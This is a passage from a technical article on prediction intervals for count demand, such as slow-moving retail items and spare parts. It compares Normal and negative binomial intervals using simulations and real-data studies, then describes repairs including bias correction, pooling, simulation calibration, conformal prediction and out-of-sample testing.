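| 0 to 12 | Normal, cut at zero and rounded down | 94.5% | 23.0 |
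| 0 to 13 | Negative binomial, shortest | 95.6% | 21.8 |
| 0 to 16 | Negative binomial, equal-tailed | 97.7% | 20.5 |

The equal-tailed negative binomial interval is 4 units wider than the range 0 to 12, but its penalties for misses are about 6.5 points lower. Rounding the Normal limit from 12.8 down to 12 adds 0.9 to the score, even though both limits cover the same outcomes, because the score measures each miss from the stated limit. Rounding only one model's limits can make the comparison give a false result.

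The gap is smaller for the ranked probability score, which has an expected value of 2.22 for the true distribution and 2.30 for the Normal after conversion to whole-number probabilities. About 90% of this gap comes from cumulative probabilities at 1 to 6 units, well below the upper limit. The score for the 97.5% quantile is more relevant to a decision that depends on that quantile.

Over a short period, a correct model can score worse than an incorrect one. In 94.5% of weeks, the range 0 to 12 scores 4 points better than 0 to 16 because it is narrower. In the other weeks, it scores between 36 and 156 points worse. Over 52 independent weeks, the range 0 to 12 has a 33% chance of the better total score. Detecting its disadvantage with 80% probability takes about 1,080 weeks if both intervals are scored on the same weeks, or about 6,900 weeks for each interval if they are scored on different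 weeks. Testing the upper miss rate of the Normal interval takes only about 275 forecasts, so that test is better for finding this fault in a single item. Scores are more useful for ranking models over many items and dates.

### Evidence from simulated counts

Hasan, Murshed and Hasan (2026) come close to comparing the distributions alone in *Bayesian credible and prediction intervals for the two-parameter negative binomial (NB2) model*. They simulated independent negative binomial counts with a constant mean, estimated the parameters from 20 to 200 observations, and predicted one further count. Their Bayesian negative binomial interval averages over plausible values of μ and r. Their simplest Normal interval uses the sample mean and variance, with the lower limit cut off at zero and both limits rounded outwards. The table gives the coverage and average width of nominal 95% intervals.

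| True μ and r | Observations | Negative binomial | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3, r = 1 | 200 | 97.8%, 12.4 units | 96.1%, 10.3 units |
| μ = 5, r = 1 | 20 | 96.7%, 21.5 units | 94.3%, 16.0 units |
| μ = 5, r = 1 | 200 | 97.9%, 19.9 units | 95.5%, 16.2 units |
| μ = 5, r = 0.1 | 20 | 96.5%, 53.9 units | 93.3%, 30.9 units |
| μ = 10, r = 10 | 200 | 95.8%, 17.3 units | 97.1%, 18.5 units |

The Normal does well in most of these rows if we judge only by total coverage and width. The study does not report upper and lower misses separately, but we can calculate them from the true parameters. At μ = 5 and r = 1, the Normal interval is 0 to 16 and the negative binomial interval is 0 to 20. Demand exceeds the Normal interval in 4.5% of periods and the negative binomial interval in 2.2%. The negative binomial's expected interval score is only 6% better, at 25.2 compared with 26.8.

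When overdispersion is mild, as in the last row, the Normal interval gives less protection against high demand than the negative binomial interval. With the true parameters, the Normal interval is 1 to 19 and the negative binomial interval is 3 to 20. The Normal interval is wider only because it starts lower, and demand exceeds its upper limit 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the negative binomial.

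Hasan and colleagues also applied both methods to the number of days that each of 146 schoolchildren was absent in a year, which had a mean of 16.5 and a variance of 264. The negative binomial gave a 95% interval of 0 to 61 days for another child, and the Normal gave 0 to 49. The upper limits differed by 12 days, but there were no later data to test the intervals.

Homburg and colleagues simulated time series of Poisson counts whose mean had a multiplicative trend and monthly seasonality and also depended on the previous count. They fitted the correct count model and a Gaussian regression to 1,000 series per setting, then checked how often each model's upper limit exactly matched the true 95% quantile, after rounding the Gaussian limit up. With 250 months of data and a baseline mean of about 7, the count model matched it in 77% of series without trend or seasonality, and the Gaussian model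 in 55%. With the strongest trend and seasonality, the rates fell to 49% and 11%.

In that last setting, the average excess of demand above the limit (counting periods without an excess as zero) was 65% higher with the Gaussian model's limit than with the true quantile, and 12% higher with the count model's limit. These figures exaggerate the effect of the choice of distribution, because the Gaussian regression had an additive trend and seasonality and a constant variance, while the simulated process was multiplicative. The count model also had an advantage because it belonged to the same family as the process that generated the data.

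The later work by Weiß and colleagues covers more than 17,000 scenarios, again with 1,000 simulated series in each. They measured the squared distance between each forecast distribution and the true one. In the large majority of scenarios, the Normal forecasts were clearly worse, even with the half-unit correction. The gap was largest at low means and grew with overdispersion and with dependence between periods. The gap was also clearer with longer histories, because more data improve the count model's estimates but cannot correct the Normal's shape. The Normal did rather well only for counts with a fixed maximum and a nearly symmetric distribution.

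Both studies measure accuracy against a known distribution, not the coverage of 95% intervals. They support the count model as a description of small counts, but they do not show how much the coverage of a shop's intervals would change.

### Evidence from shops and spare parts

In September 2026, Damato and colleagues ran a broader test on real demand, comparing 11 forecasting methods on their four data sets. The two test periods were 28 days long for daily data and 6 or 12 months long for monthly data. One method combines exponential smoothing with a negative binomial distribution. Two others use Gaussian distributions. One of these two models the switches between periods with and without demand, and the other keeps the forecast mean positive.

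The table shows the 97.5% quantile score divided by the average error, on the training data, of a forecast that repeats the last value. The scaled error of the mean forecast is in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Car parts | Pasta | Walmart sample | Air force spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.117 (0.840) | 0.135 (0.730) | 0.264 (0.835) | 0.407 (0.704) |
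| Gaussian, demand switches | 0.134 (0.852) | 0.141 (0.766) | 0.351 (0.854) | 0.429 (0.703) |
| Gaussian, positive mean | 0.146 (1.611) | 0.143 (0.753) | 0.338 (0.844) | 0.429 (0.715) |
| Distribution of past sales | 0.146 (0.838) | 0.146 (0.740) | 0.276 (0.899) | 0.400 (0.703) |

The Walmart result is the strongest evidence against the Gaussian. The two Gaussian models' quantile scores are 28% and 33% worse than the negative binomial's, but their mean forecasts are only 1% to 2% worse, so better means can hardly explain the gap. Damato and colleagues attribute it to the Gaussian's symmetric tails, which fit neither frequent zeros nor occasional large orders. A poor estimate of the variance could also contribute, since the models differ in more than their shape.

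On pasta sales, the gap is only 4% to 6%, and the Gaussian models' mean forecasts are 3% to 5% worse, so the choice of distribution may explain little of the gap. On car parts, one Gaussian model forecasts the mean so poorly that its quantile score is weak evidence about the Normal. On air force parts, the mean forecasts are about equally accurate, and the negative binomial's score is 5% lower. Using the distribution of past demand does slightly better still.

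The Gaussian models do much worse at the median for the air force parts, where their scores are 70% to 74% higher than the negative binomial's. Demand is zero in 90% of months, so the correct median is usually zero, but a Normal distribution's median equals its mean. The gap on the Walmart data also widens further into the upper tail, and at the 99.5% quantile the Gaussian scores are about twice the negative binomial's.

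These are quantile scores, not coverage rates, and a model can have a better score even if demand still falls outside its intervals too often. Two test periods are also a small sample, because an unusual month could affect hundreds of series at once.

*Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, January 2026), an earlier study of more than 40,000 series from five data sets, shows that a count distribution cannot make up for a poor forecast of the mean. On the full set of 30,490 Walmart series, a negative binomial model fitted separately to each series had a scaled 99% quantile score of 2.24, against 3.00 for a Gaussian one. The negative binomial model scored better even though its mean forecasts were much worse, with a scaled error of 2.07 against 1.14. But the 99% quantile of each item's own past sales scored 1.24, far better than either model. The paper cites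 Kolassa's retail study, among others, as earlier evidence that such simple forecasts are competitive.

The study of 1,046 US car parts by Snyder, Ord and Beaumont is less relevant to the choice between the Normal and the negative binomial, because in the version published in 2012 they compared the negative binomial with the Poisson and a Poisson with a separate probability of zero. They concluded that stock planning needs distributions more flexible than the Poisson and parameters that change over time.

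### Where the negative binomial fails

The negative binomial cannot represent demand that varies less than a Poisson, because its variance, μ + μ²/r, is always above the mean. Suppose ten regular customers each buy one unit a week with probability 80%, independently of one another. Mean demand is 8, but the variance is only 1.6. The closest negative binomial fit has a very large r, which makes it practically a Poisson, and its interval is 3 to 14 even though demand can never exceed 10. The correct equal-tailed interval is 5 to 10, and the Normal interval is 5.5 to 10.5. Their expected interval scores are 5.3 and 5.9, compared with 11.0 for the negative binomial.

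Excess zeros cause a different problem, because the same parameter r controls both the share of zeros and the length of the upper tail. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 15, a negative binomial must have 30% zeros. If an item has the same mean and variance but sells nothing in half of all weeks, perhaps because the shop does not always display it, no value of r fits both the variance and the share of zeros.

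Hasan and colleagues tested this case by setting 20% of counts to zero and drawing the others from a negative binomial with mean 12.5 and r = 10. The overall mean is 10 and the variance is 47.5. A negative binomial with that mean needs r of about 0.54 to produce 20% zeros, which implies a variance of about 195. The fitted model is a compromise between matching the zeros and matching the other counts, and its upper limit is too high. With 200 observations, its 95% intervals were 36 units wide on average and covered virtually every outcome, whereas the correct interval is 0 to 24. The Normal intervals were 24 units wide and covered 98.0%, which is almost exactly the correct coverage. A shop that stocked up to the negative binomial's limit would hold about 12 unnecessary units.

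Heavy tails affect coverage less for a single period than for totals. Hasan and colleagues replaced the gamma distribution of the buying rate with a lognormal one that had the same mean and variance but made extreme rates more likely. With μ = 5, r = 1 and 100 observations, the negative binomial interval for one count still covered 97.3% of outcomes, close to the 97.9% on true negative binomial data. For the average of 30 future counts with μ = 10, the negative binomial interval's coverage fell from 95.6% to 89.6%, while the Normal interval covered 93.9%. The negative binomial fit had underestimated the variance, which matters more for an average over many periods than for a single quantile.

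Even when demand follows a negative binomial distribution, a poor estimate of r can also make the negative binomial interval worse than a Normal one. If the forecaster used the correct mean but estimated r = 5 for the slow-moving item, the interval would be 0 to 10. It would cover 91.4% of weeks and have an expected score of 27.2, compared with 23.0 for the interval of 0 to 12 from a Normal with the correct variance.

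Hasan and colleagues report a more extreme case. Besides the Bayesian intervals, they built negative binomial intervals by simulating from maximum-likelihood estimates. At μ = 5 and r = 1, these covered only 67.7% of outcomes, even with 200 observations. Their average width was 8.7 units, close to the 9 units of a Poisson interval with that mean, which suggests that the fitting routine often failed and returned a very large r. Both the Bayesian fits and the Normal intervals captured the extra spread, so the data contained enough information to detect it. A forecaster can catch this failure by checking whether the fitted variance, μ + μ²/r, is far below the sample variance.

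Even careful estimates of r are uncertain when the demand history is short. Hasan and colleagues tried three prior distributions for μ and r. With μ = 5, r = 0.1 and 20 observations, the average width of the Bayesian interval ranged from 43 to 62 units, depending on the prior. Coverage stayed between 95.6% and 97.1%, but a buyer would have to order very different quantities.

### Distributions with an extra parameter

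More flexible distributions let the share of zeros vary separately from the upper tail. The hurdle-shifted negative binomial has a separate parameter for the probability of zero and models positive demand as one plus a negative binomial count. The Tweedie distribution describes the total of a Poisson number of orders, each with a gamma-distributed size. It has a positive probability of zero, and its variance is φμ^ρ, where μ is the mean, φ sets the spread and ρ lies between 1 and 2. For a given mean and variance, changing ρ still changes the share of zeros.

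In the January study, researchers tested these alternatives with TiDE, a fairly simple neural network that learns from all the series in a data set. They changed only the network's output distribution and trained the network ten times with each one. This comparison is fairer than most of the tests above, although the fitted means could still differ. The table shows the change in the scaled quantile score compared with the negative binomial, so negative values are improvements.

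| | Walmart | Online store | Monthly "Auto" series | Car parts | Air force spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweedie, 95% quantile | −0.04 | +0.13 | −0.15 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Tweedie, 99% quantile | −0.13 | −0.97 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Hurdle-shifted, 95% quantile | −0.03 | +0.21 | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Hurdle-shifted, 99% quantile | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The Tweedie distribution improved the 99% quantile on all five data sets, but its results at the 95% quantile were mixed. The study did not test the 97.5% quantile, which is the upper end of a 95% interval.

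The September tests did include that level. A smoothing model with a Tweedie distribution scored 0.239 on the Walmart sample, compared with 0.264 for the negative binomial. On the other three data sets, the scores differed by at most 0.001. The Tweedie model also tracks the probability of a sale separately from the mean, so its advantage on the Walmart data may come from this separate tracking rather than from the distribution. Like the Normal, the Tweedie is continuous over positive values, so its upper limits are usually fractions, and the forecaster has to convert it to whole-number probabilities before comparing its log score with a count model's.

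## What to change when the intervals fail

A forecast may fail a coverage test because its mean is biased, its spread is too small, its shape is wrong or it updates too slowly. Each fault needs a different repair. The failed test does not identify the fault, but the pattern of misses usually narrows the possibilities.

| What the backtest shows | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misses mostly above the interval | Mean too low or, if the mean is right, an upper tail that is too light | Compare average sales with the average forecast and correct the mean, then consider a count distribution |
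| Too many misses on both sides | Spread too small, often because r is too large or the interval ignores estimation error | Re-estimate r and add parameter uncertainty |
| Misses concentrated in one season | Wrong seasonal form, or one spread for the whole year | Correct the seasonal mean, then give the season its own r |
| Misses in runs | Level that adapts too slowly, or a missing influence such as a price change | Update the level faster or add the missing predictor |
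| Coverage far above the model-implied level | Stock-outs that hide high demand, or an r that is too small because the model treats promotions as noise | Check the stock records, then add the predictors and re-estimate r |
| Items covered well, but totals missed | Forecast errors that items or shops share | Model the shared influence or widen the interval for the total |

When the lower limit is zero, you can distinguish a forecast mean that is too low from a spread that is too small only by comparing average sales with the average forecast.

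### Correct the mean before widening anything

Widening an interval around a biased mean can restore its coverage but leaves the misses on one side. Suppose the errors are Normal and the forecast is one standard deviation too low. The 95% interval then covers only 83% of outcomes. Making it 35% wider brings coverage back to 95%, but demand still exceeds the upper limit 5% of the time, twice the 2.5% target. Moving the original interval up by one standard deviation also restores 95% coverage, without widening it, and leaves 2.5% of outcomes outside the interval on each side.

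Lee and Scholtes simulated this fault in series of 120 values, using a forecast that was wrong by one standard deviation of the random error. One step ahead, nominal 80% intervals from the usual formula covered 59% of outcomes. Adding the average past error to the forecast and basing the interval width on the variation in those errors raised coverage to 79%.

A biased mean also distorts the estimate of the spread. If the forecast is 3 units too low every week, the average squared error rises by 9, and this may inflate the fitted overdispersion. The forecaster should re-estimate r after correcting the mean.

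For counts, a simple correction is to multiply each forecast by the ratio of past total sales to past total forecasts, which keeps the mean positive. If the bias differs between seasons or promotions, each group needs its own ratio. But the ratio for a single item is often too noisy to use. For the slow-moving item with μ = 4 and r = 1, total sales over 39 weeks have a mean of 156 units and a standard deviation of 28, so a ratio of 1.18 could easily arise by chance.

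Pooling items within a group helps when the intervals fail. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* estimates each item's rate as (a + Y)/(b + S), where Y is the item's sales over S periods and a/b is the average rate of its group. With a = 6 and b = 20, the group average is 0.3 units a week. An item with no sales in 10 weeks gets a forecast of 0.2 instead of zero, which falls to 0.05 after 100 weeks without a sale. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) extends this method by giving less weight to an item's older sales history.

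### Re-estimate the spread

Once the means are right, the forecaster can estimate one r for a group of similar items from

1/r = Σ[(y − μ)² − μ] / Σμ²

where the sums run over all items and weeks in the group. This is the negative binomial variance formula, rearranged for means that differ. A group can also be a season or a promotion status.

An estimate of r from a single item is unreliable. With 52 weeks of sales for the slow-moving item and a known mean, 1/r has a standard error of about 0.49 around its true value of 1. Within one standard error, r ranges from 0.7 to 2.0, and at r = 2 the upper limit is much too low. Pooling 25 such items with independent errors narrows the range to between 0.9 and 1.1.

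Pooling items of very different volumes can introduce a new error, because r may change with the mean. In Huang's model of weekly syphilis cases in Japan, the fitted r rises from 6.6 in a prefecture that has had no cases to 55 in one with 80 a week. At a mean of 80, the standard deviation is 32 cases with r = 6.6 and 14 with r = 55, so a single r taken from the small prefectures would make the intervals for large ones more than twice as wide as they should be.

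A compromise is to let every item have its own r but pull uncertain estimates towards a common pattern. *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) sets 1/r almost equal to κ², where each series has its own κ, drawn from the positive half of a Normal distribution centred on zero. The model learns the scale of that distribution from all the series. This pulls series with little data towards the Poisson, which is risky for stock decisions because a new item with highly variable demand will at first get an upper limit that is too low.

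Parameter uncertainty is the last thing to address. The simulation method, which draws new values of μ and r for each simulated demand, matters most for items with only a few months of history.

### Calibrate the limits by simulation

Another repair keeps the simple form of mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error but replaces the multiplier 1.96. Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, developed it for laboratory and medical counts. Their interval runs from m − q_L × s to m + q_U × s, where m is the estimated mean and s² is the variance of a future count plus the variance of m. They find the two multipliers as follows:

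1. Fit the model to the historical counts.
2. Simulate 10,000 new histories from the fitted model, each with one further count to predict.
3. Refit the model to each simulated history, which gives each its own m and s.
4. Choose a trial value of q_U and calculate the share of the further counts that are at or below their upper limits.
5. Raise q_U if the share is below 97.5% and lower it if the share is above, halving the search range each time, until the share is within 0.1 percentage points of the target.
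6. Find q_L in the same way from the lower limits, and apply both multipliers to the original m and s.

The refitting in step 3 makes the limits account for estimation error, and the separate searches allow for skewness. Menssen and colleagues give an example with 66 counts of bacterial colonies, which had a mean of 25 and a fitted r of about 12. Calibration changed the negative binomial interval from 7.9–42.3 to 9.9–44.7. The width barely changed, but the multipliers went from 1.96 on both sides to about 1.73 below the mean and 2.23 above it.

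In simulations with 5 to 100 historical counts, limits based on the Poisson variance covered as few as 58% of new counts when the data were overdispersed. The mean plus or minus two standard deviations covered close to 95% with a long history, but at low means nearly all the misses were above the upper limit. The calibrated intervals covered close to 95% with as few as five overdispersed historical counts, and each limit on its own covered close to 97.5%. They were slightly too wide when the history was short and the data were not overdispersed.

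For slow sellers, Menssen and colleagues recommend calibrating only an upper limit, because the lower one will be zero. The negative binomial version often can't be fitted to such data. With a mean rate of 0.1 and ten or fewer historical counts, the fitting routine found a solution for less than half of the simulated data sets, and for only 24.5% in the worst case. The reported coverage excludes the data sets where fitting failed. A version in which the variance is a constant multiple of the mean did not have this problem.

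The method calibrates the interval to demand simulated from the fitted model rather than to actual demand. If the model's mean is biased or demand has jumped to a new level, the simulated coverage will still reach its target, but the real coverage will not.

### Use past forecast errors

Past out-of-sample errors reflect both model error and random demand. Lee and Scholtes sort k such errors and add those ranked ⌊0.025k⌋ + 1 and ⌊0.975k⌋ + 1 to the new forecast to get the lower and upper limits of a 95% interval, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They fit the model to a window of fixed length each time. With a growing window, the early errors would come from less precise fits and would overstate the uncertainty of the latest forecast.

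Conformal prediction uses past errors in a similar way but chooses the rank so that coverage has a guarantee for a finite sample. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, describe the basic version, split conformal prediction. The forecaster fits the model on one part of the history, calculates n absolute errors on the rest, and takes the error with rank

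k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The interval is the forecast plus or minus that error. If the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It is therefore no larger than the chosen error with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

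The rank must not exceed n. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) writes this condition as α ≥ 1/(n + 1). A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 past errors, and a separate 97.5% upper limit needs at least 39. If a program has only seven errors and uses the largest, its guaranteed coverage is at most 7/8, or 87.5%.

Suppose the forecast for the slow-moving item was 4 units in each of 39 past weeks. Eight weeks had no sales, and the three highest sales were 11, 15 and 18 units. The rank for a 95% interval is 40 × 0.95 = 38. The 38th smallest absolute error is 11, from the week with 15 sales, so the interval is −7 to 15, which becomes 0 to 15 because sales can't be negative.

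A buyer who needs the upper limit should use signed errors, sales minus forecast. The rank is then 40 × 0.975 = 39, which corresponds to the largest error, 14, so the upper limit is 18. With a long enough history of negative binomial demand, absolute errors give an upper limit of 13 units, while signed errors give the correct 16.

### Ties, zeros and rounding

Because counts produce many equal errors, coverage can be much higher than 95%, though the guarantee of at least 95% still holds. For example, if an item sold nothing on 37 of 39 days and one unit on each of the other two, and the forecast was zero every day, the 38th smallest error is 1. The interval is therefore 0 to 1, even though 0 alone would have covered 37 of the 39 days.

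*COINS* (2026) develops its conformal theory for errors without ties and suggests breaking ties at random. In the version given by *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026), each possible outcome gets the p-value

p = [number of larger past errors + V × (1 + number of equal past errors)] / (n + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1, and the interval keeps outcomes with p above 0.05. For this item it always keeps 0, and it keeps 1 only when V is above 2/3. That removes the excess coverage, but a shop can hardly decide by lot whether to stock a unit, so random tie-breaking is more useful in tests than in published intervals.

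Many zeros can also make the interval too wide on days when sales are not zero. *Classification-Powered Conformal Inference for Zero-inflated Outcomes* (Li, Diaz-Rincon and colleagues, 2026) first predicts whether the outcome will be zero. If so, the method issues the single value 0, and otherwise it issues an interval with an adjusted coverage target. If it predicts zero on 60% of days and is right on 98% of them, the intervals on the other days need coverage of only (0.95 − 0.6 × 0.98)/0.4 = 90.5%. Coverage still averages 95% with shorter intervals, but it is lower on the days when sales are likely. The outcomes in the paper are zero or continuous, not counts.

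Rounding forecasts does no harm if the forecaster rounds past and new forecasts the same way. Suppose past forecasts were 0.4 units and the chosen error, 2.6, came from a day with 3 sales. Adding that error to a new forecast of 0.4 gives an upper limit of 3. If the program rounds only the new forecast, to zero, the upper limit falls to 2.6 and the interval excludes 3.

### Why drift and seasonality break the guarantee

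Sales errors are rarely exchangeable, because their size depends on when they occur. For example, the seasonal item with r = 5 has mean weekly demand of 5 in low season and 20 in high season. If the forecast means are correct, the 95% quantile of the absolute errors in low season is 6 units. Using that quantile in high season gives an interval of 14 to 26, which covers demand in only 49% of weeks. Upward drift in sales also makes the intervals too narrow, because the old errors come from a time of smaller and less variable demand.

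Lee and Scholtes advise removing seasonality and trend before collecting errors, but this corrects only the mean. The forecaster can also divide each error by its predicted standard deviation, √(μ + μ²/r), and then multiply the chosen value by the new week's predicted standard deviation. In the example, the high-season interval becomes 2 to 38 and covers 95% of weeks, though almost all the misses are above it.

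*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new errors. Measures based on exact overlap are less helpful for counts. For example, errors from forecasts of 3.6 and 3.7 units can never be equal, so their distributions don't overlap even though they are nearly the same.

Results on real data vary with the kind of series. *pyconformal* (2026) applied split conformal prediction separately at each horizon, using all errors known when each forecast was made. It reached its 90% target on three long series, including 7,305 days of births in the United States. Coverage was much worse on the short, irregular series in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026). Its 95% conformal intervals for customers' monthly spending in a marketplace covered 92%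 of outcomes when demand was smooth, but about 74% when it was intermittent. On monthly M5 unit sales, intervals around a simple seasonal forecast covered 86% for smooth items, 79% for intermittent ones and 68% for items whose sales were both rare and variable in size. Short calibration histories probably contributed to the low coverage, because each test used only eight forecast origins.

Coverage can be right on average but wrong for months at a time. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) found that the coverage of 80% intervals from pretrained models for daily bike rentals in Washington sometimes fell below 60% over 100 consecutive forecasts. One of the repairs they compared was a conformal method that adjusts its target after every hit or miss. For forecasts by the model Chronos one to four days ahead, this method had average coverage of 80.3%, but its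 coverage over 100 forecasts typically differed from 80% by 10 percentage points, compared with 7.9 points for the unrepaired intervals.

Their own method reduced the difference to 5.1 points, with average coverage of 82.3%. It divides each error by the model's predicted spread, then forecasts the size of the next scaled error from the latest squared error and the previous variance estimate. A large error therefore widens the next interval immediately, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. The advantage was smaller for 95% intervals at longer horizons. The data contain thousands of rentals a day, so the results may not carry over to items whose demand is often zero.

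### Widen the interval for a total

When items or shops share errors, the forecaster can estimate the extra variance directly from past totals. Huang did this for the national disease totals whose intervals had been too narrow. For each past week, the forecaster subtracts the forecast from the total, divides by the predicted standard deviation and squares the result. The average of these squares should be about 1. If it is higher, the forecaster multiplies the distance from the forecast mean to each limit by the square root of the average, so an average of 2.25 makes the interval 1.5 times as wide. If it is lower, the interval stays as it is.

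The adjusted intervals were 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide as the originals and covered 92% to 96% of weeks. Each adjustment used only earlier weeks, so this was a fair test of the rule.

The syphilis results also show the limits of widening the interval. Clinics everywhere reported fewer cases in weeks with public holidays, and the national total fell below the original interval in 56% of those weeks. After the adjustment, coverage was 95% in other weeks but 92% overall, which implies that the interval covered only about six in ten holiday weeks. The forecast mean was too high in those weeks. Huang suggests adding holiday indicators to the model, which would correct the mean without widening the interval for the rest of the year.

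### Test the repair on new data

Any repair needs to be tested on a period that was not used to choose it. Suppose a forecaster widens the intervals until they contain demand in 50 of the 52 test weeks. Coverage is now 96%, but the same procedure would give 96% for any forecast, even a random number. Kupiec's test and the Wilson interval are then meaningless, because they assume that the number of misses was not fixed in advance.

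Choosing the best of several repairs can also make coverage look better than it is. Intervals with a true coverage of 90% have a 10% chance of containing at least 50 of 52 outcomes. If a forecaster tries ten repairs with that true coverage and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will contain 50 or more. Repairs tested on the same weeks tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers that chance, but trying several still makes a misleading result more likely than trying one.

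The safest order is to fit the model on the oldest data, choose the repair using later data, and test it on the latest. Cho and Matteson chose their variance model this way, using later data reserved for calibration. Huang developed the disease model on syphilis data and tried earlier versions on two other diseases. Huang reserved a fourth disease, picked by a fixed rule, for the final test, which followed a protocol written beforehand.

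Forecasters can test a repair that updates itself, such as a conformal interval, in a rolling-origin backtest like any other interval rule. At each origin, the repair may use only errors from forecasts whose target weeks have already ended. If the repaired interval fails and the forecaster changes it again in response, those test weeks become calibration data, and the next version needs a new test period.
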